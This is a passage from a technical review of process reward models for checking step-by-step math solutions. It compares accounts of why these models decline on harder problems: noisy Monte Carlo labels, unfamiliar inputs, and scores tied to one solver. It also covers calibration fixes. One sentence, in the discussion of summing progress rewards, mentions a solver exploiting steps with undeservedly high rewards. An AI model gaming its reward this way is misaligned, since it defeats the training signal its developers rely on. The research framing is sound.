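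Xie and colleagues then tried to remove the labels that were wrong because of self-correction. They had a language model check each successful continuation for a later step that explicitly revised or rejected the step under test. If it found one, the continuation counted as a failure. In the example above, a continuation that corrected the claim about 481 would no longer give the false step a positive label.

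With a 7-billion-parameter judge, this raised label accuracy by between 1.4 and 7.2 points, depending on the completer. Self-correction is therefore a source of noise, but about three in ten labels were still wrong afterwards. Some may be wrong because the completer used the right value without mentioning the earlier mistake. Others mark correct steps as wrong because the completer failed to reach the right answer from them, and removing false successes can't correct those labels.

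The scores of their trained PRMs on the prime-factor problem also suggest that wrong labels don't explain every error. The PRM trained on unfiltered Monte Carlo labels gave the false claim about 481 a score of 0.89, and the one trained after the correction gave it 0.43. But the first PRM also gave 0.59 to the last step, which states the wrong final answer. Nothing is left to continue at that point, so the Monte Carlo label for such a step would be 0, which is correct. The high score must therefore be approximation error.

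### Whether PRMs inherit the noise

If PRMs learn from labels that credit wrong steps, they should be especially poor at finding errors in solutions that reach the right answer. *ProcessBench* contains 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter network, one on the *Math-Shepherd* Monte Carlo labels and one on human labels, and tested both on these solutions. The copy trained on Monte Carlo labels located the first error in 1.2% of them, and the copy trained on human labels did so in 28.2%. The training datasets also contain different solutions, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

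*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) tests this kind of noise more directly, though it trains the PRM differently. The PRM learns from final answers alone, on the assumption that a solution with a right answer contains no wrong steps. The researchers replaced some of the sound training solutions with flawed ones that were still labeled "correct". First-error F1 on *ProcessBench* tended to fall as the share of flawed solutions grew, but the method remained fairly robust. Flawed solutions with right answers can therefore harm a PRM, but this result doesn't suggest that a few would ruin it.

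The way PRMs rank whole solutions also suggests that Monte Carlo labels train them to predict the final result instead of judging each step. Zhang and colleagues found that in best-of-N selection, PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels usually performed best when only the last step's score was used. PRMs trained on human or judge labels did better with the product or the minimum of all the step scores.

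However, PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels don't all fail in the same direction. RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, an open PRM trained in roughly the same way as *Math-Shepherd*, accepted 99.0% of the error-free GSM8K solutions but only 45.2% of the error-free Omni-MATH ones. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data accepted 95.0% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions, but it located only 4.0% of the first errors in flawed ones. Different completers could produce this contrast if one caused correct steps to be labeled wrong and the other caused wrong steps to be labeled correct. The contrast could also come from differences between the networks or their training solutions, so the direction of a PRM's mistakes is not enough to identify the cause.

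### How far to trust a positive label

A hard label is the same whether 1 of 16 continuations succeeds or all 16 do. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models how much less reliable the label is when only one succeeds. It studies PRMs for problems that include images, using a dataset with 16 continuations for each of about 3.17 million steps.

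In their model, r is the completer's true chance of success from a step, and a positive label is reliable if r is at least a chosen value τ. Since r is unknown, they assume it varies between steps according to a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. For a given r, the number of successes in N continuations follows a binomial distribution, so after k successes the updated distribution of r is Beta(a + k, b + N − k). The chance that the label is unreliable is the probability, under this updated distribution, that r is below τ. It always falls as k rises.

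For example, let a = b = 1, which makes every success rate equally likely at the start, and let τ = 0.25. With 16 continuations, the model gives these results:

| Successes out of 16 | Chance that the positive label is unreliable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 4 | 43% |
| 8 | 1% |

Treating steps with only one or two successes as wrong made the PRMs worse. On a human-labelled benchmark, one PRM's F1 for judging individual steps was 65.1 when a positive label required a single success, 64.3 when it required at least two, and 63.0 when it required three. Training on the success rate itself gave 61.5. Li and colleagues suggest that the steps with few successes include correct steps in hard problems as well as wrong steps that the completer happened to repair, and a stricter threshold rejects both.

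The model also doesn't measure whether the step is correct, because it defines reliability by the completer's success rate. If the completer recovered from a wrong step 70% of the time, the step would average about 11 successes out of 16 and look very reliable. A larger N would make the estimate of r more precise, but the step would still be wrong. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same group, trains PRMs to predict the success rate and how certain that prediction is. It avoids this objection by treating the label as a forecast.

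Li and colleagues also calculate the effect of randomly flipping a share η of the labels. In their simplified PRM, the part of the average squared training update that depends on how informative a step is gets multiplied by 1 − 4η. At η = 0.25 that part disappears, and random noise adds to the updates from every step. This helps to explain why adding more data with noisy labels brings little improvement. But random flips alone would not explain why PRMs get worse on harder problems. The mistakes would have to depend on difficulty, as they did in the measurements by Ding and colleagues.

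### The prediction and the main objection

If the labels are at fault, replacing them with more accurate ones should help most on hard problems and so flatten the decline. A fair test has to keep the solutions the same. Comparing PRM800K with the Monte Carlo datasets can't isolate the effect of labelling, because they also differ in solver, problems and size. If better labels raised F1 by ten points on both GSM8K and Omni-MATH, the improvement would be worth having, but label errors would not explain the decline.

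The main objection is that PRMs trained on human labels decline as well. The PRM trained on PRM800K lost 24 points of first-error F1 between GSM8K and Omni-MATH, although its labels were made without a completer. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM lost almost the same number of points but started lower, so it lost half of its score while the human-labelled PRM lost about a third. Some Monte Carlo PRMs fell much further, including one by Zhang and colleagues that went from 74.0 to 19.8, so bad labels could still account for part of the decline.

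Human labels are noisy too, which could support blaming labels in general. In *ProcessBench*, the first three annotators agreed on the location of the error in 66.7% of the flawed GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. But annotators' difficulties with Olympiad problems can't have affected this PRM's training, because the human labels in PRM800K cover only MATH problems. Its F1 still fell by 18 points between MATH and Omni-MATH.

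Critic models fit this account even less well, because they judge solutions without special training on step labels. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used as a critic, fell from 76.2 on GSM8K to 52.2 on Omni-MATH, nearly the same drop in points as for the PRM trained on human labels.

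## The view that the learned scorer fails outside its training data

A PRM can learn from perfect labels and still misjudge steps that are unlike its training data. Training fits the network's scores to the labels of the training steps, but the cross-entropy penalty doesn't determine the score of a step that resembles none of them. On this view, the decline is mostly approximation error, r − l, and would appear whatever the labels were.

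Suppose the labels are exact, and wrong steps come in two kinds, arithmetic slips and overlooked cases. The training set contains thousands of slips but few overlooked cases, so the network's scores are off by 0.05 on average for slips and by 0.5 for overlooked cases. If 95% of the wrong steps are slips, as might happen on easy problems, the average error is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.07. If only half are slips, the same network, trained on the same labels, has an average error of about 0.28.

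Failure outside the training data would explain why the PRM trained on PRM800K did so much worse on Olympiad problems, even though people had labelled its training data. But the drop doesn't show that unfamiliarity was the cause, because Olympiad problems are also harder. Comparing a PRM's scores with the labels its own labelling method would have assigned gives better evidence.

### Testing a PRM against its own completer

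Qiao and colleagues made this comparison with a PRM for problems that include images. They built it on InternVL3-8B, a model that reads both text and images, and trained it on Monte Carlo labels from 16 continuations per step. They excluded one problem set, Geometry3K, from the training data and held back a fifth of every other set. For each test step, they subtracted the completer's observed success rate from the PRM's score. The test labels came from the same completers as the training labels, so solver mismatch could not have affected the comparison.

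The PRM's errors centred on zero with some spread on held-out problems from MathV360K, which the training data covered, but they were much larger on Geometry3K. Even a perfect PRM would show some spread, because the observed success rate is an estimate from 16 continuations. The standard deviation of that estimate is largest when the true success rate is 0.5, where it is √(0.25/16) = 0.125. This limit applies to both sets, so sampling noise probably explains little of the difference.

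This is the most direct evidence that approximation error grows on unfamiliar problems. But it covers only one familiar set and one unfamiliar set, and success rates on Geometry3K may be harder to predict for reasons other than unfamiliarity.

Qiao and colleagues then measured success rates with a weaker solver, InternVL2.5-2B. The PRM's scores were now too high on average, both on UniGeo, a geometry set that the training data covered, and on MathVision, which it did not cover and where the overestimate was larger. Solver mismatch is the natural explanation on UniGeo, because the training data covered those problems and only the solver had changed. On MathVision, approximation error may also have contributed. Separating the two would require the original completers' success rates on the same MathVision steps, which this test did not measure.

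### A PRM that allows for its own uncertainty

Qiao and colleagues designed BayesianPRM to reduce both kinds of error. It has 20 small scoring layers on top of one shared network. Each layer includes a different fixed random function so that the layers don't all learn the same scores. Another small network sets each layer's weight for each step. It learns from held-out data to give more weight to the layers whose scores best predict how many continuations succeed.

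A last adjustment gives more weight to layers with low scores, because the researchers expect overestimates. It multiplies each layer's weight by e^(−r/0.05), where r is the layer's score, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two equally weighted layers score a step 0.9 and 0.7, the combined score falls from 0.80 to about 0.70. If they score it 0.90 and 0.88, it stays at about 0.89. The adjustment therefore helps only where the layers disagree, as they might on unfamiliar steps, and does almost nothing when every layer overrates a step by the same amount.

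The table gives averages over four image benchmarks, with InternVL3-8B as the solver. The squared error, or Brier score, is the mean squared difference between a PRM's score and the solver's observed success rate. A PRM that always answered 0.5 would have a squared error of at most 0.25. The last three rows use extra calibration data, for which InternVL3-8B itself wrote the continuations.

| Method | Squared error | Best-of-16 accuracy |
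|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, no PRM | – | 54.3% |
| Standard PRM | 0.209 | 55.0% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.173 | 56.5% |
| Histogram binning, with calibration data | 0.279 | 54.4% |
| Quantile regression, with calibration data | 0.167 | 56.0% |
| BayesianPRM, with calibration data | 0.123 | 56.8% |

Overestimates made up 93% of the standard PRM's squared error. BayesianPRM reduced the error, and fitting its layer weights to the test solver's own continuations reduced it further. Data closer to the target helped, as this view predicts, but using it also removed some of the mismatch between solvers. Best-of-16 accuracy barely changed, presumably because the candidates' ranking stayed nearly the same.

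Histogram binning replaces each raw score with the average success rate of calibration steps that had similar scores. It did worse than the standard PRM, which had somewhat more training data. The calibration problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so a raw score of 0.8, for example, probably corresponded to a different success rate on the new benchmarks than on the calibration problems. Quantile regression, the method of Park and colleagues, retrains the network on the calibration data, so its correction can depend on the step as well as the score.

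BayesianPRM also raised the step-level F1 for error detection from 59.8 to 62.2 on a benchmark with human step labels. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that its last adjustment can only lower scores, which suits cases where overestimates dominate. They also acknowledge that the best strength for this adjustment varies between datasets.

### Unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar steps

A solution can be unfamiliar to a PRM because of its question or, even when the question is familiar, because of the solver's steps. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) calls these cases question OOD and step OOD (OOD means "out of distribution"). PRM800K and the *Math-Shepherd* data contain only problems from GSM8K and MATH, so Olympiad questions are unfamiliar to PRMs trained on these datasets.

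Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle in which the solver must find the largest of five numbers from their pairwise sums. GPT-4o reasons about the sums and calculates, a large Qwen model sets up equations, and a small Qwen model tries possibilities one by one. A PRM trained on one of these styles may be less reliable on the others.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found differences of this kind on a larger scale in *LSR-Ben*. They had several models answer the same questions, converted the solutions into vectors with Qwen3-8B, and plotted them in two dimensions. Different models' solutions generally had quite different distributions. This shows that a network's vectors can reflect differences between solvers, but not that those differences cause a scorer's mistakes.

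RetrievalPRM, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, makes unfamiliar inputs look more familiar by showing the PRM similar examples. It first looks for similar questions:

1. A language model called Sentence-BERT converts every question in a pool into a vector that represents its meaning.
2. Principal component analysis shortens the vectors, keeping the directions in which they vary most.
3. The system compares the target question's vector a with each stored vector b by cosine similarity, a·b/(|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way.
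4. It puts the closest questions into the PRM's input, along with their solutions and step labels.

The system then searches only the solutions to those similar questions for steps that resemble the one under review, because similar wording can mean different things in different problems. The letter p, for instance, could stand for a prime number in one problem and a probability in another. The instructions also tell the PRM to ignore examples that don't help.

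Zhu and colleagues trained versions with and without each kind of retrieval, all on PRM800K. The table gives their first-error F1 on *ProcessBench*.

| Examples in the input | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.9 |
| Similar questions | 74.9 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 65.0 |
| Similar steps | 67.5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
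| Both | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 |

Zhu and colleagues report that RetrievalPRM's advantage grows with difficulty. It does grow against the earlier PRM trained on PRM800K, which RetrievalPRM beat by 6 points on GSM8K and 13 on Omni-MATH, but the two PRMs differ in more than retrieval. Compared with the version without retrieval, RetrievalPRM gained the most on GSM8K, at 9.0 points, followed by 6.4 on Omni-MATH, 4.4 on OlympiadBench and 3.6 on MATH. Adding retrieval widened the drop from GSM8K to Omni-MATH from 14.7 points to 17.3.

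This pattern still fits the idea that familiarity matters. PRM800K covers MATH, where retrieval helped least. It doesn't cover GSM8K, but the retrieval pool also included the *Math-Shepherd* data, which covers GSM8K, so the system could find close matches for those questions. Neither source included the Olympiad sets, where the gains were between those on MATH and GSM8K. Retrieving similar steps alone helped more as problems got harder, adding 1.9 points on GSM8K and 5.4 on Omni-MATH.

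The improvement may have another cause, since labelled worked examples could help a scorer on any problem, familiar or not. The search is also crude because, as Zhu and colleagues note, two questions with similar wording may need quite different mathematics.

### The same PRMs with different solvers

If unfamiliar steps cause errors, a PRM should give worse guidance to solvers unlike the one that wrote its training solutions. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used seven open PRMs to guide Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems and the 2024 AIME competition. They compared best-of-N and two kinds of step-by-step search against majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs no PRM.

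On the MATH problems, searches with some PRMs improved steadily as the number of candidates grew, while searches with others did worse than majority voting. The table gives the results for the Llama solver with five of the PRMs.

| PRM | Base model | Source of training solutions | Step-by-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Mistral-7B | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | Worse than majority voting |
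| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | Worse than majority voting |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Worse than majority voting |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Fine-tuned Llama-2 and Qwen2-Math models | Improved with more candidates |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math models | Improved with more candidates |

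With the three less successful PRMs, best-of-N usually worked better than search. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the PRMs misjudging steps in unfamiliar solutions, which does more damage in a search. On AIME, the gains were moderate with all the PRMs, even though larger sets of samples from the solvers contained a right answer much more often.

These results don't isolate the effect of an unfamiliar solver, because the PRMs also differ in base model and labels. Both successful PRMs in the table started from a specialised mathematical model, and a judge had filtered the Qwen PRM's Monte Carlo labels. A PRM doesn't need to have trained on a solver's solutions to guide it well, since the Qwen PRM worked with the Llama solver even though all its training solutions came from Qwen models. Sharing a base model with the solver doesn't guarantee good guidance either, since the RLHFlow PRMs started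 from the model that served as the Llama solver and still guided it badly.

The RLHFlow pair allows a cleaner comparison, because both PRMs have the same base model and differ mainly in their training solutions. The DeepSeek solutions averaged 58.4 tokens per step and 333 tokens per solution, while the Mistral solutions averaged 46.6 tokens per step and 237 per solution. With the same solver and number of candidates, searches guided by the DeepSeek-trained PRM used nearly twice as many tokens as those guided by the Mistral-trained one. Liu and colleagues suspect that each PRM learned to prefer steps of the length common in its training data. The difference in output is larger than the difference in the training data, but a search applies the preference at every step, so a small bias could accumulate.

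In one example, the task is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The search guided by the Mistral-trained PRM ended after 890 tokens with 660, which contains two sixes. The search guided by the DeepSeek-trained PRM took 2,419 tokens and found the right answer, 2220. Each PRM scored the final line of its own search at 0.81.

Liu and colleagues also found mistakes that unfamiliarity can't easily explain. Even on problems from MATH, which was part of their training data, PRMs rejected correct steps, accepted wrong ones and misidentified where errors occurred. One PRM gave the correct simplification of √242 to 11√2 a score of only 0.53. In another case, a solver treated a shorter side of a right triangle as its hypotenuse, and the PRM gave the resulting wrong answer 0.99. Approximation error or bad labels could account for such scores.

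### Unfamiliar subjects

Most PRMs learn only from mathematics, so other subjects are a natural test of this view. Sun and colleagues collected 3,595 solutions by 15 language models to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. At least three annotators looked for the first error in each solution, and the team discarded the roughly 15% that failed its quality checks, mostly because the annotators reached no majority. They tested 13 PRMs and 11 general language models. The table gives the first-error F1 for some of these models, with the general models answering without a long reasoning phase.

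| Scorer | *ProcessBench* | Science and logic, average | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL | 73.6 | 28.8 | 44.8 |
| VersaPRM (8 billion parameters) | 51.5 | 34.1 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-32B as critic | 65.9 | 36.7 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as critic | 79.8 | 55.4 | 24.4 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash as critic | 83.4 | 63.8 | 19.6 |

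The large Qwen PRM was almost as good as DeepSeek-V3.2 at mathematics but 18 points worse on science and logic. The general models' scores also fell by 20 to 30 points, so the new problems are probably harder for any scorer to check. The solutions are also longer, averaging 13.7 steps compared with 7.1 in *ProcessBench*. But the Qwen PRMs' scores fell considerably more, which suggests that their narrow training contributed to the drop.

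VersaPRM, whose training data covers subjects beyond mathematics, lost only 17 points. It did much worse than the large Qwen PRM on *ProcessBench* but came within about three points of it on science and logic, despite having about a ninth of the parameters. This supports the idea that broader training data reduces the decline. However, its results varied by subject. It beat the large Qwen PRM by 11 points in biology and 31 in abductive reasoning (finding the cause of an observation), but trailed it by 18 points in physics and 23 in computer science.

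The comparison also favoured VersaPRM in one respect. VersaPRM returns only scores, so Sun and colleagues chose a threshold for it in each subject using 40 labelled solutions, whereas the Qwen PRMs output verdicts directly. Broader training data doesn't always help much. Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL, whose training data included planning problems, scored only 2.3 points higher on science and logic than the mathematical Qwen PRM of the same size.

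Unfamiliar subjects mainly made the PRMs too lenient. In biology, the large Qwen PRM passed 94% of the sound solutions but located only 20% of the first errors. Sun and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. When the first error was a false piece of outside knowledge, the four best PRMs missed it 67% of the time on average, compared with 51% for errors of logic. The four best general models missed 29% of the knowledge errors and 25% of the logic errors. A PRM can't recognise a false claim about biology without knowing the biology, so some of these failures may come from gaps in the base model's knowledge as much as from the limits of the PRM's training data.

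*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested whether step labels for mathematics help a PRM choose solutions in other subjects. The team trained reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics, code and general conversation. One version of each model learned only from whole-response labels, while the other also learned from Monte Carlo step labels, which covered only mathematics. The team then used each version to choose the best of 64 solutions.

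On MATH problems, the step labels helped both the smaller and the larger model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they made the smaller model worse and the larger one better, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they did the opposite. Hou and colleagues conclude that PRMs struggle to generalise beyond the tasks with step labels. But results that change direction with model size could also be mostly noise, and they show only that the benefit of mathematical step labels was unreliable on the other two sets.

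The same team found more consistent evidence about the training data. For a fixed amount of mathematics data, reward models did better with more questions than with more solutions per question. This is expected if coverage matters, because another solution to the same question adds less variety than a new question. Changing the solver did less harm, and the PRMs still generally outperformed the outcome models in mathematics when Llama3-8B replaced the team's own GLM4-9B.

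### Solutions that revise themselves

Reasoning models often write long drafts in which they try an idea, notice a problem and start again. PRM800K and the *Math-Shepherd* data come from older solvers that usually wrote short solutions without such revisions. For a PRM trained on this data, a long draft may be out of distribution even if the problem and its subject are not.

*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) reports that existing PRMs are better suited to scoring finished responses than the draft reasoning that precedes them. To address this, it trains on drafts paired with the final responses that follow from them, using one reward for individual steps and another for the whole draft.

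Self-revision also makes "first error" ambiguous. In the prime-factor example from Xie and colleagues, the solver wrongly treats 481 as prime. If it later factors 481 as 13 × 37 and corrects its answer, the false claim is still the first wrong step, but the final argument no longer depends on it. A scorer could correctly flag the step or correctly accept the conclusion, but first-error F1 can reward only one of these verdicts.

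A solution's overall score then depends heavily on how developers combine the step scores. Suppose the PRM gives four steps 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 because the second step is a mistake that the third repairs. The minimum is 0.1, the product is about 0.07, and the last score is 0.9. With the minimum or the product, best-of-N could therefore reject a solution that ends correctly, even if the PRM judged every step correctly.

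Common labelling rules make this worse. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) notes that many methods treat every step after the first mistake as wrong, so a PRM trained on such labels learns to reject the correction along with the mistake. The paper instead distinguishes error propagation, where a later step builds on the mistake, from error cessation, where the solver stops relying on it. A language model used this scheme to label 1.7 million samples for training a 7-billion-parameter PRM. Labels matter as much as unfamiliar inputs here, since adding long drafts to the training data would not help if the labels marked every successful correction as wrong.

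Successful corrections may be less common than the length of these drafts suggests. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that reasoning models mostly confirm their first candidate answer in what they write after it. Training on drafts with more of this reflection improved accuracy, but by making the first answer right more often. The analysis doesn't cover corrections made before the first candidate answer. A passage that only confirms an earlier result is still unlike the steps in older training sets, so a PRM may score it badly.

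### What the view predicts

If the learned scorer is the main problem, exact labels on the same training solutions will not prevent the decline, because the scorer would still have to extrapolate to inputs that its training data doesn't cover. Adding harder problems, other subjects or solutions by newer solvers should reduce the decline, even if the added labels are somewhat noisy.

The prediction is only useful if "unfamiliar" is defined independently of how badly the scorer performs. Difficulty is the main confounder, because the problems missing from a training set are often the hardest ones. A fair test would compare two equally difficult sets of problems, only one of which resembles the training data, and use the same solver and labelling method for both. The geometry test by Qiao and colleagues controls for the completer but not for difficulty.

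The decline of general critic models on harder problems is as hard to explain on this view as on the view that blames labels. Olympiad mathematics may be rare in their general training data too, but if that were enough to explain the decline, almost any failure could be attributed to unfamiliarity. The evidence against this view would be stronger if a PRM trained on many accurately labeled Olympiad solutions still checked new Olympiad solutions much less well than solutions to easy problems.

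## The view that a score is valid only for one solver

A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels predicts one completer's success, so its score can stay accurate for that completer after a developer switches to a weaker or stronger solver. People who hold this view consider the outdated score correct for the old completer and would measure success again with the new solver. A larger network or cleaner labels for the old completer would only predict that completer's success more precisely.

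### Correctness and value

A step's value is the chance of reaching the right answer from it, so the value depends on the solver that continues from there. Suppose a solution to a hard problem begins by restating the question accurately. That step is correct whichever solver continues, but its value is only 0.02 for a solver that gets the problem right once in fifty attempts, and perhaps 0.9 for a much stronger one.

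Zhang and colleagues tried a search that kept the candidate with the highest correctness score at each step. They expect value models to suit search better, because a correct step may still not lead to the answer.

The distinction also affects how developers should combine step scores. Multiplying them suits scores for correctness but not values, because each value already accounts for everything that comes after the step. Suppose one solution has values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and another has 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The first has a higher last value, but its product (0.07 against 0.09) and minimum (0.2 against 0.3) are lower, so either rule would select the worse solution.

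In practice the choice matters less than this example suggests. The table gives the average best-of-8 accuracy over seven test sets for two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training labels | Solver | Last score | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (*Math-Shepherd*) | 7B | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 7B | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
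| Monte Carlo (*Math-Shepherd*) | 72B | 69.3% | 69.5% | 69.4% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 72B | 68.6% | 69.4% | 69.2% |

With the smaller solver, the last score works best for the Monte Carlo PRM and the minimum score works best for the human-labelled PRM, as the theory predicts. But the differences are only about one point, and with the larger solver the last score has no advantage for either PRM.

### Rewarding progress under a separate prover

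If a score depends on which model continues the solution, developers can choose that model deliberately. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reward each step by how much it changes the chance that a second model, which they call the prover, finishes correctly. If v_t is that chance after step t, the step's progress is v_t − v_(t−1). They multiply this by a weight and add it to the usual reward for reaching the right answer.

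They give two reasons for not simply rewarding correct steps or high values. First, a solver may have to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on its way to an answer, so they want rewards that raise final accuracy. Second, a value mixes the quality of the latest step with the quality of everything before it. Suppose the latest step lowers one candidate's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55 and raises another's from 0.30 to 0.50. A search that ranks by value keeps the first candidate, although its latest step made success less likely. Adding progress, the change in the chance of success, with a weight of 1 gives the first candidate 0.50 and the second 0.70, so the search keeps the second.

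It is also natural to combine progress rewards by adding them up. The intermediate values cancel, so the total is the last value minus the starting one. This works exactly only when the values are exact. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first posted in 2024, describes PURE, a method based on the premise that summing imperfect step rewards amplifies their errors and lets the solver exploit steps with undeservedly high rewards.

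The prover has to differ from the solver to improve on rewarding final answers alone. Standard reinforcement learning already estimates how much each step changes the solver's own chance of success, so also rewarding that change produces the same updates. A very weak prover fails from nearly every step and a very strong one succeeds from nearly every step, so neither one's success rate distinguishes good steps from bad ones. When Setlur and colleagues trained solvers on the success rates of strong provers, the solvers learned only to rephrase the question.

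One way to make a stronger prover is to sample K continuations from the solver and keep a correct one if there is any. If the solver's own chance is q, this prover's chance is 1 − (1 − q)^K, the same formula that gives the probability of a positive hard label. Suppose the solver succeeds 10% of the time after a bad step and 30% after a good one:

| Prover | Success after the bad step | Success after the good step | Difference |
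|---|---|---|---|
| The solver itself | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Best of 4 | 34% | 76% | 42 points |
| Best of 32 | 97% | nearly 100% | 3 points |

The experiments followed this pattern. With a 2-billion-parameter solver from Google's Gemma series, a best-of-4 prover guided search better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. With a 27-billion-parameter solver, a 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the solver itself. Setlur and colleagues prove, for an idealised form of training, that the guaranteed improvement grows as the prover's progress scores vary more across the solver's possible steps, and shrinks if the prover and solver rank those steps in opposite ways.

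The reinforcement learning results are hard to reconcile with the strict version of this view. Training with progress rewards gave over 7% higher test accuracy than training with outcome rewards alone. The PRM stayed fixed and continued to help even though the solvers became stronger than their provers within a few updates. The weakest prover, with 2 billion parameters, was the best choice even for the 9-billion-parameter solver. A score can therefore be a poor forecast for the current solver and still be a useful reward, at least alongside a reward for the final outcome. Setlur and colleagues expected further gains from updating the prover during training but were unable to test this, and they leave open how to choose good provers for a solver that keeps changing.

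### Scores compared with measured success rates

Park and colleagues measured how far PRM scores are from solvers' actual chances of success. Six solvers each wrote eight solutions to each of 500 MATH problems and the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. From every step, the same solver then wrote eight continuations, and the team compared their success rate with the PRM's score for that step.

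The table gives the expected calibration error for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, before and after a correction. This error is the difference between the average score and the average success rate in each group of steps with similar scores, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. "Solved" is the share of problems the solver gets right in a single attempt. The R1 models are distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

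| Solver | MATH solved | MATH error, before → after | AIME solved | AIME error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.24 → 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.24 → 0.15 | 2.7% | 0.28 → 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.16 → 0.14 | 9.3% | 0.40 → 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.10 → 0.09 | 8.9% | 0.35 → 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.13 → 0.09 | 7.8% | 0.48 → 0.08 |
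| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.11 → 0.09 | 14.1% | 0.51 → 0.07 |

Overestimation made up 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH and over 96% on AIME. Park and colleagues conclude that PRMs overestimate most for weak solvers and hard problems. On MATH the weakest solvers do have the largest errors, much as Qiao and colleagues found when they tested a weaker solver on image problems. On AIME the order is nearly reversed, and R1-Qwen-7B, the solver with the most right answers, has the largest error. Perhaps the PRM detects the weakest solver's mistakes and scores them low, while the R1 models write plausible steps that seldom lead to the answer.

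Some of this overestimation may not be a fault in the PRM. Its developers kept only the Monte Carlo labels that agreed with a judge about where the first error was, which brings its scores closer to correctness than to value. A correct opening step in an AIME problem should get a high score for correctness, but a low one as a forecast of whether a 1-billion-parameter solver will reach the right answer. However, the *Math-Shepherd* PRM, which learned from unfiltered Monte Carlo labels, overestimated in a similar way.

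### The correction by quantile regression

To correct the scores, Park and colleagues fine-tuned the PRM on measured success rates for 500 other MATH problems. The new version estimates the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate at each step. The true rate should fall below the 10% quantile only one time in ten, so this quantile serves as a cautious estimate.

The training penalty produces this caution. If p is the measured success rate and r the prediction for quantile β, the penalty is β(p − r) when the prediction is too low and (1 − β)(r − p) when it is too high. With β = 0.1 and a measured rate of 0.3, the penalty is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for predicting 0.5 but only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for predicting 0.1.

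The errors on AIME fell sharply even though the correction used only MATH problems. But a scorer can easily achieve a low expected calibration error when the solver nearly always fails. Park and colleagues note that a scorer that gave every step the dataset's average success rate would have zero expected calibration error, even though it could not distinguish one step from another.

A PRM can also forecast well on average and still select solutions poorly. ReasonEval-7B, another PRM in the study, was fairly well calibrated from the start. Yet when it chose among 64 solutions by R1-Qwen-7B, it got 62.8% of the MATH problems right, less than the 75.6% the solver got in a single attempt. The Qwen PRM began with worse calibration but reached 86.4%.

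### What overestimation costs

A user who relies on an inflated score will sample too few solutions. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number of samples needed for a chance C of at least one success is at least

log(1 − C) / log(1 − p).

To have at least a 90% chance of getting a right answer, a user needs 4 samples if the success rate p is 0.5 and 22 if it is 0.1. If the PRM predicts 0.5 when the true rate is 0.1, the user draws 4 samples and has a 34% chance of getting a right answer.

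Park and colleagues tested this rule with a target of 99% and a maximum of 64 samples. The uncorrected Qwen PRM overestimated success so much that the rule allowed only about one sample per MATH problem, which left Llama-3.2-1B at 22.8% accuracy, against 47.6% with all 64 samples. With the corrected PRM's 10% quantile, Llama used 64% of the maximum and reached 46.2%. Qwen-2.5-7B needed only 23% of the maximum to reach 83.7%, against 85.4% with all 64. On AIME, however, the corrected PRM required at least 91% of the maximum with every solver.

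### Updating the PRM as the solver trains

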